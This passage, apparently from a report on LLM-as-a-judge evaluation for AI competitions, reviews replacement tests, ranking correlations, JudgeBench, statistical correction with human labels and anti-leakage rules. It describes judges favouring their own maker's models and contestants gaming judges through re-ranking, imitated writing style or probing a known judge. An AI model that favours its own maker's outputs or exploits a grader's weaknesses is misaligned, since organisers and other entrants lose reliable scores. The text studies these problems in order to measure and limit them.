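A percentage or a kappa still doesn't tell an organiser whether a grader is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace that question with one that has a yes-or-no answer: could the LLM take the place of one of the human annotators? The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

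1. Leave out one annotator, here called A.
2. For each item, measure how well A's verdict agrees with those of the remaining annotators, and how well the LLM's verdict does.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM agrees with them at least as well as A does, and the share on which A agrees at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the LLM's share is larger than A's share minus a margin ε (epsilon), by more than chance would explain.
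5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin gives the LLM some credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose the LLM and annotator A do equally well on 65 of 100 items, the LLM does better on 20, and A does better on 15. The LLM then does at least as well as A on 85% of items, and A does at least as well as the LLM on 80%. This 5-point lead could easily be luck, but with a margin of 0.15 the LLM only has to show that it isn't more than 15 points behind, and it passes comfortably. With the expert margin of 0.2, it would pass against A even if the 20 and the 15 were swapped, so an LLM can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

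Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 or earlier on ten sets of items. At least one LLM passed on every set except MT-Bench, the collection of chat questions on which Norman and colleagues measured position bias. GPT-4o didn't pass on MT-Bench even though it matched the majority of the experts 68% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched each other (66%). When grading summaries, most of the models could stand in for an annotator on coherence and relevance but not on fluency or factual consistency with the source.

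In many competitions, each annotator judges only a few items. Omar and colleagues designed a successor test for this case, which needs several verdicts per item but doesn't depend on who gave them. It draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one at random with the LLM's, and compares the panel's agreement before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The LLM passes if the panel's disagreement grows by no more than 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, and the mixed panel's alpha must be above 0.56 by more than chance would explain.

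This study tested 18 LLMs as judges, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They passed in 35% of 201 combinations of judge and task when asked to reason step by step, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every judge passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging loneliness, even though people agreed about it almost perfectly.

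One of the tasks, labelling small photographs, has known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The newer test is unreliable when people barely agree, because its margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, an LLM that guessed at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their tasks where people chose between generated outputs, and competitions need this kind of judgement most. Calderon's test has the opposite weakness, because noisy annotators make it harder for any LLM to pass.

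Neither test measures which contestants benefit from the judge's errors. A judge could pass even if all of its mistakes favoured models from its own maker, so an organiser still has to compare the judge's rankings with the human ones.

### Tau at the top of a ranking

A grader's ranking of systems can look excellent overall but be poor where it matters. In 2024, the organisers of a TREC search task had both people and an LLM-based tool called Umbrela judge which passages were relevant to each query. The two resulting rankings of the 75 competing systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that Umbrela could replace fully manual judging.

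Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated tau for the systems that people had ranked highest:

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The overall figure is high because most pairs of systems are easy to order. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, many of which match a good system with a plainly bad one, and nearly any grader will order those correctly. Pairs among the top 20 systems make up only 190 of the total, about 7%, but roughly 30% of the reversals. The system that people ranked first came sixth in Umbrela's ranking, and the one Umbrela ranked first came fifth in theirs.

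Some of this drop would occur with any grader. The best systems are close in quality, and people had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, so a second group of human assessors would probably also have disagreed with the first more often about the top systems. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the differences. The organisers would need a second set of human judgements on the same queries to find out how much.

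*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Dietz co-wrote, tested a grader for long reports and found almost the same correlation on a subset of high-priority systems as on the whole field, so the drop isn't inevitable either. The grader uses an LLM to write questions that a good report should answer, then checks whether each report answers them. Its ranking had a tau of 0.73 with a ranking based on questions written by people, but only 0.51 with a ranking judged entirely by people. An organiser who compares a grader with a partly automated standard, like the first of these, can therefore overestimate how well it would replace human judges.

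### Contestants that use the judge as a ranker

Clarke and Dietz have a second argument, which would hold even if tau were high at the top. A search engine and an LLM judge both predict which passages are relevant, and the search engine puts those passages first. Any team can therefore add the judge, or something close to it, as the last stage of its own system, and the rules of such tasks generally allow this.

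Clarke's team designed one entry in the same competition to rank differently under Umbrela than under human assessors. They pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade the pool, and then had an LLM compare the best passages in pairs. The entry came fifth under Umbrela and 28th under human assessors. This gap is hard to put down to noise because the team had set out to produce one.

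Another entry used an LLM to re-rank the results of the organisers' baseline system. This raised the baseline from seventh to third place when Umbrela judged the results, and from ninth to fourth when people did. As in translation, re-ranking with a grader can improve the results as well as inflate their score.

The two researchers then simulated every contestant doing this. They re-ranked all the systems' results with Umbrela's judgements and scored them again. The human scores consistently improved, so the teams would have had good reason to adopt the method. But Umbrela was now scoring orderings it had produced, and its scores could no longer reveal the mistakes in them. Tau fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems and 0.44 for the top 20. For the top five it was −0.40, which means that Umbrela and the human judges disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect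 ordering of the passages, Umbrela gave twelve systems more than 0.95, while people gave them between 0.68 and 0.72.

The simulation is an extreme case, because real teams would use different models and prompts, but it shows that a validation result may not hold for later entries. A tau from a year in which few contestants used LLM judges is poor evidence for a year in which most do, and Clarke and Dietz predict that the correlation will weaken over time. Organisers therefore need to repeat the check on each year's entries.

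### Contests to build graders

Some competitions evaluate the graders themselves by comparing their output with human labels. WMT runs one for translation every year alongside its main task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes three subtasks: scoring single segments of translation, marking the errors in them, and correcting those errors. The material came from that year's main task and from "challenge sets" that the organisers and entrants created.

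Large LLMs ranked translation systems well, but older metrics that use a reference translation scored individual segments better. An LLM may therefore suit an organiser who only needs a ranking, but not one who wants to show entrants which sentences their systems translated badly.

Results for single answers and for whole systems can differ for chatbots too, as they did with Han and Kim's two best judges. Gera and colleagues built a separate benchmark, *JuStRank* (2025), to test how well LLM judges rank systems rather than how well they judge single answers.

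Kaggle hosted a contest for LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, in which entrants predicted which of two chatbot answers a user had preferred. Golubev's *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* describes how the winner used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the predictions of a large one. The winner split the data into five parts and trained models with 70 billion or more parameters on different combinations of them. The winner then trained five copies of a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate the large ones and averaged the five into a single model. The resulting grader learned from human votes and takes less compute to run than the large models.

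A grader trained to predict users' votes learns their biases, and the contest rewards it for doing so. If users favour long or well-formatted answers, the grader is most accurate when it predicts that they will choose those answers. Its accuracy is also limited by the noise in single votes.

### Marketing and law

In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 people who work in advertising and marketing compared ideas that 16 LLMs had written for 100 brands. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same 11,012 pairs under three prompts. The Spearman correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. Bhat and colleagues, who work at the company Springboards.ai, conclude that LLM judges shouldn't be used to rank models for this kind of work.

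However, the human ranking barely separated the models. The best model beat the worst in only about 61% of comparisons, and most win rates lay between 45% and 55%. The researchers calculated the correlations separately for three kinds of task, so each model had only about 460 human comparisons per ranking, which gives a standard error of more than 2 percentage points for a win rate. Many neighbouring models would probably change places if another group of professionals voted, so even an excellent judge couldn't have come close to a correlation of 1.

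On the "wild ideas" writing task, with the same prompt, Claude's scores correlated with the human ranking at 0.63 and Gemini's correlated with the same ranking at 0.30. Noise in the votes can't easily explain a difference that large. The low correlations probably come from both unreliable judges and human votes that barely establish a ranking.

In German law, Nagl and colleagues report much better results. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored solutions out of 100 with a detailed rubric, and its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three blind reviewers. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 for whether a solution passed or failed. The judge's scores differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 10.8 points. The highest and lowest of the three human grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so if grades are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would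 differ from the average of the other three by about 13 points.

The ranking of the 12 LLMs in the benchmark also changed little when the researchers replaced the judge with any of five others. Each new ranking had a Spearman correlation of between 0.92 and 0.97 with the original. This shows only that the judges agree with each other. People graded just 15 LLM-written solutions, little more than one per system, so there is no human ranking to compare with the machine one.

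Nagl and colleagues also ran Calderon's test. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five reviewers and passed, while the other four judges failed. On solutions written by LLMs, which are the ones that matter in a competition between LLMs, the winning rate fell for all six judges, and to zero for GPT-5.4-mini.

The samples are too small to settle the matter. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 solutions, well below the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. On the LLM-written solutions, with about nine grades per reviewer, even a good grader would have struggled to pass. But the simple correlation was also lower on those solutions, at 0.64. Organisers should validate a grader on outputs from the actual contestants, since a good result on human writing may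 not carry over.

### Severity and difficulty

Human graders differ in strictness as well as in accuracy. If each grader sees only some of the outputs, a contestant may lose points because its grader was strict. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes, have long used models that separate strictness from accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to human and LLM ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The summaries were rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

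For any two neighbouring scores, *c* and *c* + 1, the model is:

log(probability of *c* + 1 / probability of *c*) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold for the step from *c* to *c* + 1

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1 and everything else is 0. A rater deciding between a 3 and a 4 will then give the 4 with odds of *e* to 1, or about 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 will give it only half the time. The program estimates all these values together, so it can treat a 3 from a strict rater as evidence of the same quality as a 4 from a lenient one.

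The human ratings came from three experts and five crowd workers, and the machine ratings from 17 small open models with up to 14 billion parameters. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each rater scored, the Spearman correlation between human and machine quality estimates was 0.37. Leaving out the smallest LLMs raised it only to 0.41, but also leaving out the crowd workers raised it to 0.69. The choice of human raters thus changed the result far more than the choice of models, and the same LLMs could look mediocre or fairly good depending on who supplied the labels.

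Cong and colleagues also examined which items were hard to judge. They call an item hard if its ratings differ greatly from their statistical model's predictions, even after the model accounts for quality and severity. People and LLMs had trouble with different items. On factual consistency, 75% of the items were hard for LLMs and 51% for people, while on coherence 35% were hard for LLMs and 57% for people. Across all items, the correlation between human and machine difficulty was only 0.09.

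That correlation is probably somewhat too low, because an estimate of difficulty from eight people's ratings is noisy. Low difficulty also means only that a group's ratings were predictable, and the LLMs may have been predictably wrong about coherence. Still, the researchers could partly predict from features of the article and summary which items would be easy for people but hard for LLMs, so an organiser with a limited budget for human judging could send those items to people first.

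### Taste and correctness

People can disagree because they differ in skill, as the experts and crowd workers in that study may have, or because they like different things. Among the marketing professionals, Americans tended to prefer OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower with British and Australian voters. None of these groups is wrong, but averaging their votes produces a ranking for a mixed audience that may not match any one group's taste.

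Tests of whether an LLM can replace an annotator favour the majority's taste by design. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks where annotators choose between categories, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views. An LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test separately for each group if a competition wants to represent them all.

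An informal experiment on essays shows how well LLMs can predict popular taste. Scott Alexander runs an annual contest on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in which readers score one another's reviews. For *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, philosophybear had two Claude models, Haiku and Opus, score 57 of the entries. Each model read the essays in pairs and gave both a score from 0 to 10. Every essay appeared in ten pairs, five times first and five times second. The average of the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking, and the models' top five included four of the five finalists in the sample.

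The readers' scores are a better standard than single votes. By philosophybear's estimate, about 32 people scored each essay. If the scores of two individual readers have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* readers has this reliability:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.5, the reliability is 0.5 for one reader and 0.97 for 32. Even a perfect predictor of the readers' taste has an expected correlation with their votes no higher than the square root of the reliability, which is 0.71 for one reader and 0.98 for 32. The noise in the votes therefore explains very little of the gap between 0.76 and 1. philosophybear puts the corrected correlation at 0.80, but these assumptions give 0.77.

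The experiment has several weaknesses. The sample included none of the winners, because those essays were too long or their authors had withdrawn them. It included 20 essays from outside the readers' top 50, which are easier to tell from the finalists, so the correlation may be lower among the best entries, as it was at TREC. The results were already public, so they could have been in the models' training data, though philosophybear thinks this unlikely. In the first run, 14 files were damaged, and some contained several essays joined together. All the outliers in the comparison with the readers were damaged files, so checking a grader against people can expose faults in the data as well as in the grader.

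The models ranked the fifth finalist, an essay about early clinical trials, only 19th. philosophybear suspects that it appealed to readers with a medical background, who are common on a blog written by a psychiatrist. The correlation can't show whether the models missed something good about the essay or judged it as readers elsewhere would have.

philosophybear then asked Opus to predict how the blog's readers would vote, instead of asking it how good the essays were. This raised the correlation to 0.82, although the improvement over Opus's original scores may be due to chance. Opus now gave different scores to essays on stereotypically masculine and feminine subjects, a distinction that had nothing to do with the readers' actual ranking and hadn't affected its judgements of quality. philosophybear suspects that the new scores were better predictions but worse assessments of what each essay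 deserved. An organiser who chose a judge only by its correlation with the votes would pick the new prompt anyway.

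## What a grader is worth when it is no more able than the contestants

Organisers most want to rank the newest systems, and those may be better at the task than any available grader. A common reply is that the grader doesn't have to be as able as the contestants, because judging an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

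The reply holds only if the output contains something the grader can check. If a system answers a physics question with only a number, a grader without the right answer has to solve the problem itself. Two full solutions with different results are more helpful because the grader can look for the step where they diverge, but it still has to determine which version of that step is correct.

### JudgeBench

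Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges on pairs of this kind in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs has one correct and one incorrect GPT-4o answer, so a judge gets little help from differences in style. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as wrong.

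GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that made it write its own answer first. A judge that guessed, but kept to its guess when the order changed, would score 50%. (One that tossed a coin each time would score only 25%, which helps explain why some weaker models ended up well below 50%.)

GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it found the questions difficult. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The new pairs were probably a little harder for every model, since GPT-4o also did slightly worse on them, but Claude's score fell far more. A model seems to be a poor judge of answers to questions it can't answer reliably itself.

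The researchers also had four models solve the questions directly. Results for three of them, in per cent, were:

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging | All: solving | All: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

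Judging was easier than solving in mathematics and harder in programming, though there were only 42 programming pairs. Overall, the percentage of pairs judged correctly was close to the percentage of questions solved. That is a poor result for the judges, since a consistent guesser gets half of the pairs right but only about a tenth of the questions with ten options.

Later judges do much better than these older models. On the same test, o3-mini scored 80.9% when it reasoned at length. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which gives the judge criteria adapted to each pair, reports 93.3% with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The two figures are comparable only if both tests treated conflicting verdicts the same way. *JudgeBench*, Stanford AIMS Lab's entry in a measurement database, still describes the test as unsaturated, but the entry covers only 19 judges.

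The newer scores aren't evidence that judging has become easier than producing, because the pairs still contain the mistakes of a 2024 model and many current models could answer the questions themselves. A fair test for a current judge would use questions that current contestants get wrong about half the time. Judges that don't reason about the content have made little progress even on the old pairs. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that measured the similarity between numerical representations of texts scored 47.5%, no better than chance.

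### Ranking without solving

A judge that often picks the wrong answer may still pick the better system. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues had eight open models from 2024 or earlier solve mathematics problems and judge one another's solutions. When exactly one of two solutions was correct, the best judge, Qwen 2 72B, chose it 73–86% of the time, depending on the problem set. The models with fewer than 10 billion parameters were right about 55% of the time. Yet Qwen identified the better model in every comparison but one, which was between two versions of Mistral 7B that both failed nearly all the problems in that set.

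The judges seem to have recognised good models partly by their writing. They tended to choose the stronger model's solution even when it was wrong, and they mostly kept their verdicts when the researchers swapped the two solutions' results or hid the numbers. Judging this way is good enough for a ranking as long as the systems that write well also calculate well. But a contestant could train a weak model to write like a strong one, and such a judge would then overrate it.

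### Expert work

Checking a proof is harder than checking a numerical result, because a mistake can be in any step and there is no final number to compare. Much expert work has the same problem, and the most able judge available may also be a contestant.

In *K-Bench* (2026), AI agents carried out real requests from scientists. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 in 39.0% of 534 comparisons, lost 21.9% and tied the rest. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the three judges, and its scores for Opus 5 were 1.8 points lower than the other two judges' scores. That difference alone lowers Opus 5's three-judge average by 0.6 points, more than GPT-5.6 Sol's average lead of 0.42. The lead could still be real if GPT-5.6 Sol was just as strict with its own work. The researchers have put off a comparison with neutral judges until the next edition.

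*EuroExec* (2026) concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work on business decisions, but its evidence against machine judges is limited because it tested only one. It also reports that once the experts are no longer available, the researchers can't add a new model without repeating the whole evaluation.

Some expert tasks are narrower, such as checking whether a source supports a claim in a research report. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found cheap judges among the most competitive at this task. But when a person decided 378 hard cases, on which six LLM judges had disagreed, individual judges matched that person's verdict on factual support only 43–67% of the time. Some low figures were inevitable, because when judges disagree at least one must be wrong. Still, even the best judge differed from the person on about a third of these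 cases.

A newer model is not necessarily a better grader. In *RankJudge* (2026), where judges chose between two conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 was substantially more accurate than its successor, Opus 4.7. Several revised prompts did not close the gap. The researchers think Opus 4.7 decides with too little deliberation.

### What a reference answer or rubric changes

A grader that has the correct answer can compare instead of solving. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they gave GPT-4 reference solutions to mathematics problems, and it also holds for newer judges. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test based on puzzles written by people, three judges from Anthropic and OpenAI graded the same 1,540 answers against full reference answers. Any two judges agreed on 95–97% of the answers, and changing the judge changed a model's score by at most 1.6 points.

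The quality of the reference mattered too. With full references, no judge scored its own maker's models more than 1 point higher than the other judges did. With an earlier, fragmentary set, Claude Opus 4.8 favored Anthropic's models by 1.4 points. The effect is small, but it makes sense that a judge's preference for its maker's models has more influence when the reference leaves more for the judge to decide.

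Reference solutions can also mislead judges. *AgentJudgeBench* tested six judges that graded AI agents' use of software tools, with and without access to the correct solution. Agreement with the benchmark's labels fell as the tasks became harder, and it fell 1.5 times as fast without the solution. On the hardest tasks, all six judges, whatever their size, reached only 77–82% agreement without it. But access to the solution lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because they relied on it too rigidly. A judge that does this would reject a valid answer that differs from the reference, which is a serious risk with translations or proofs.

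When a task has no single right answer, a rubric can at least list what the judge should look for. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) improved GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, which was 55.6% without a rubric, by using rubrics that GPT-4o wrote itself. GPT-4o had sample answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as its own when writing them, so the gain may come partly from a stronger model's knowledge.

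The large advantage of references over human verdicts is that an organiser can reuse them. If 60 systems each answer 500 questions, judging every answer once takes 30,000 human verdicts, and each new system adds 500 more. Writing a reference takes longer than giving a verdict, but the same 500 references can be used to grade every system, including later entrants.

### Correcting a machine score with human labels

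If the grader has to work without a reference, a small human sample can correct its scores. The organiser takes the grader's average on many items, then subtracts its average error on a few that people have also judged. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For one contestant, the formula is:

estimate = grader's mean on *N* unlabelled items − (grader's mean on *n* labelled items − people's mean on the same *n* items)

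Suppose the grader passes 70% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs. On 100 other outputs that people also graded, it passes 72 and people pass 64, so it overstates the pass rate by 8 points. The corrected estimate for the 1,000 outputs is 70 − 8 = 62%.

The correction removes the grader's bias on average, but 100 labels give only a rough idea of how large that bias is. If *g* is the grader's verdict and *h* the human one, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the uncertainty is:

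variance of the estimate = Var(*g*) / *N* + Var(*g* − *h*) / *n*

The standard error is the square root of this. Because *N* is large, the first term is small, so the standard error depends mostly on how often the grader and people differ. Suppose they differ on 20 of the 100 outputs, with 14 wrong passes and 6 wrong fails. Then Var(*g* − *h*) = 0.20 − 0.08² ≈ 0.194, and the variance is 0.21/1,000 + 0.194/100 ≈ 0.0021. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points. With the human labels alone, it would be √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 4.8 points, so the 1,000 machine verdicts reduce it by only about 0.2 points.

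A better grader changes this considerably. Suppose it differs from people on only 5 outputs, with four wrong passes and one wrong fail:

| | Differs on 20 of 100 | Differs on 5 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the grader | 72 | 67 |
| Passed by people | 64 | 64 |
| Corrected estimate | 62% | 67% |
| Standard error | 4.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision without a grader | 107 | 329 |

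The organiser can get a more precise estimate from the weaker grader by applying only part of the correction. The best weight here is about 0.54, so the estimate is 0.54 × 62% + 0.46 × 64%, or about 63%. Its standard error is 4.1 points, the same as about 139 human labels would give. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone, but in practice the organiser has to estimate that weight too.

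The method requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the same material. An organiser who deliberately labels more outputs from some groups than others, as in the stratified samples described earlier, has to correct each group separately and then weight the results by each group's true share of the material.

### The limit on what correction can save

How much a grader can save depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between its verdicts and the human ones. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, each human label can be worth at most this many:

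largest gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The grader that differed on 20 outputs has a ρ² of 0.31 and a largest gain of 1.44, while the one that differed on 5 has a ρ² of 0.79 and a largest gain of 4.9.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a grader agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the contestant succeeds, ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels, can't exceed 0.5. Correcting the grader's scores with human labels then saves at most half of the labels that human grading alone would need.

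An example shows why. Suppose a contestant succeeds on 90 of 100 outputs and the grader is wrong about 10. Without a grader, the organiser has to find out how common the contestant's failures are. With one, the organiser has to find out how common the grader's errors are, and these are just as frequent. The grader still provides some information, since its rejections include real failures. How much it provides depends on where its 10 errors fall:

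| Failures caught (of 10) | Good outputs rejected (of 90) | ρ² | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 180 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 104 |

All three graders agree with people 90% of the time. As failures become rarer, the best case approaches 200 labels but never passes it.

Agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to a grader's value. As in the earlier kappa example, a grader that rejected a random tenth of this contestant's outputs would give worthless verdicts, yet it would still agree with people 82% of the time and, on average, pass the right number of outputs.

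The theorem assumes that verdicts are pass or fail and that the corrected estimate must be right on average. It also assumes that the organiser knows only what the labels show about the grader's errors, and doesn't model how those errors depend on the question. Dorner and colleagues add in a revised version that the labels must come from a random sample, so the organiser can't use earlier results to choose which output to label next. Comparing the grader's agreement with the contestant's success rate makes most sense when judging the task is about as difficult as performing it.

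The theorem does not cover head-to-head comparisons between evenly matched contestants, because each wins only about half the time and a decent grader agrees with people more often than that. But the organiser still gains little. If the grader agrees with people on 80% of comparisons and errs equally often in both directions, ρ is 0.6 and the largest gain is 1.56. A gain above 2 would require agreement of more than about 85%, which even a perfect grader may not reach when each comparison has a single noisy human verdict.

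### Why uncorrected verdicts aren't a safe alternative

Dorner and colleagues show that a grader weaker than all the contestants can reverse their ranking if an organiser skips the correction and relies instead on a large number of machine verdicts. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Contestant P gets those 80 right and 5 more, and Q gets the 80 right and 15 more. When a contestant and the grader are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the grader agrees with P on 95 questions and with Q on only 85. It ranks P first because it counts Q's 15 extra right answers as wrong.

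Real contestants don't overlap so neatly, but the ranking can still change a lot. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the order of the ten best models changed greatly, even though Llama was right 79% of the time.

### Tests of the limit

Dorner and colleagues checked how much correction could save on MMLU and on MT-Bench, the set of chat questions. The largest possible gain stayed below a factor of 2 except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU, it was often well below 2. The earlier work by others that they review rarely found gains above 50%.

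Their models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends on the judge's ability relative to the contestant's, so it still applies when both improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) provides newer evidence from conversations in which a Claude agent and a GPT-4o agent handled the same 155 tasks. A program had already determined which conversations succeeded. The judgments of Claude Opus 5.5, the best of four judges, had a correlation of 0.34 with the true differences between the agents. By the formula above, using it could save at most about 12% of the labels. The correlation for Gemini 3.5 Flash was zero.

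The same study shows why each contestant needs its own correction. Three of the judges accepted the Claude agent's failed conversations at rates 17 to 23 points higher than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. An organiser who measured the judges' leniency on GPT-4o and applied it to the newer Claude agent would have corrected too little. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o trailed the Claude agent by only 2.1 points when graded by the program, which could be chance, but by 12.2 points when graded by Claude Opus 5.5.

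The fourth judge, GPT-6 Sol, made the opposite error and rejected 79% of the successful conversations. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because in almost a third of those involving the Claude agent, the judge cited a rule that the program didn't check. Correction adjusts a grader's results to match the labels, so if the labels count a conversation that broke a rule as a success, the corrected score will too.

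### Ways round the limit

The most direct way around this limit is to make judging easier than the task, for example by giving the grader a good reference answer. A specialised grader trained on plenty of human verdicts could also work, as could a strong general model that grades weak contestants. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general version of their result. If the grader makes ε times as many errors as the contestant, where ε is at most 1, the largest possible gain is 2/ε. A grader with a tenth of the contestant's errors could therefore make each label worth up to 20, though the gain in practice may be much smaller.

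Using the grader's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts also helps. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader on MMLU, this improved precision for every contestant. The gain was slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the grader, but at most 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correcting groups of items separately, such as easy and hard questions, also rarely produced a gain above 2 for the strongest contestants.

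Other methods use information that the theorem leaves out. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and wrong passes into the estimate. An organiser who already knows roughly what these rates are needs fewer new labels. But the rates have to apply to the current contestants, and they can differ a lot between systems, as they did for the two agents above.

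An organiser can also accept some bias. The two best judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* could often settle a comparison with fewer verdicts than human voters needed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody corrected their verdicts. Their bias was small compared with the differences between most of the systems, but an organiser still needs some human votes to find such judges.

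Perhaps the most ambitious proposal uses no human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among at least three graders. In one application to existing research data, it needed no human labels where an older method used 500. The method requires the graders' errors to be independent of one another, given the true answer and features of the item such as its difficulty.

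That condition is hard for LLM judges to meet. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different makers had an average correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, about the same as in Kohli's panel. Some of this correlation may come from difficult items, which the method can allow for, but any mistake the judges share for other reasons would look like agreement on the truth. Mixing different types of judge is more promising. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open one was only 0.07, and adding five open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83.

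## Competition rules that limit gaming

Contestants can still exploit a grader whose scores are corrected with human labels. An organiser can make this harder with rules that control what contestants see, how often they may submit and who makes the final decision. Each rule has a drawback, usually more work for the organiser or less opportunity for outsiders to check the result.

### Hidden test items

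The most familiar rule is to keep the test items secret. This guards against leakage, where a system has access during the test to information it shouldn't have, such as the answers. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) consider leakage the biggest problem in testing generative models and argue that competitions offer the best defence against it. They have all worked at Kaggle, which gives them an interest in this conclusion but also more than a decade of contests to draw on.

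Two contests show how easily information leaks. In one, on detecting extraterrestrial radio signals, the organisers inserted artificial signals into real recordings but computed them at a lower numerical precision, which left a tiny difference in the averages that was enough to identify them. In the other, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data.

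Sculley and colleagues propose treating test items as leaked once anyone has shared them online or sent them to a model over the internet. On Kaggle, teams can submit programs, which Kaggle runs on its own machines without network access. This excludes models available only as an online service.

A safer method is to score entries against answers that don't exist when the entries are submitted. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published laboratory results. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize froze the submitted programs for three months, then tested them on software problems collected in the meantime.

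Outsiders can't reproduce the results while the test items are hidden. Once the organiser publishes the items, later systems may have trained on them. Sculley and colleagues accept these limits and want the field to treat each contest as a measurement at one point in time.

### What secrecy can't protect

Their argument only partly applies when the grader is a model. Anyone can query a general-purpose LLM, so a team can study a known judge for months before seeing any test items. The null model, for instance, didn't need the test questions. If a contestant has learned to write in a style the judge scores highly, it will use that style on new questions too.

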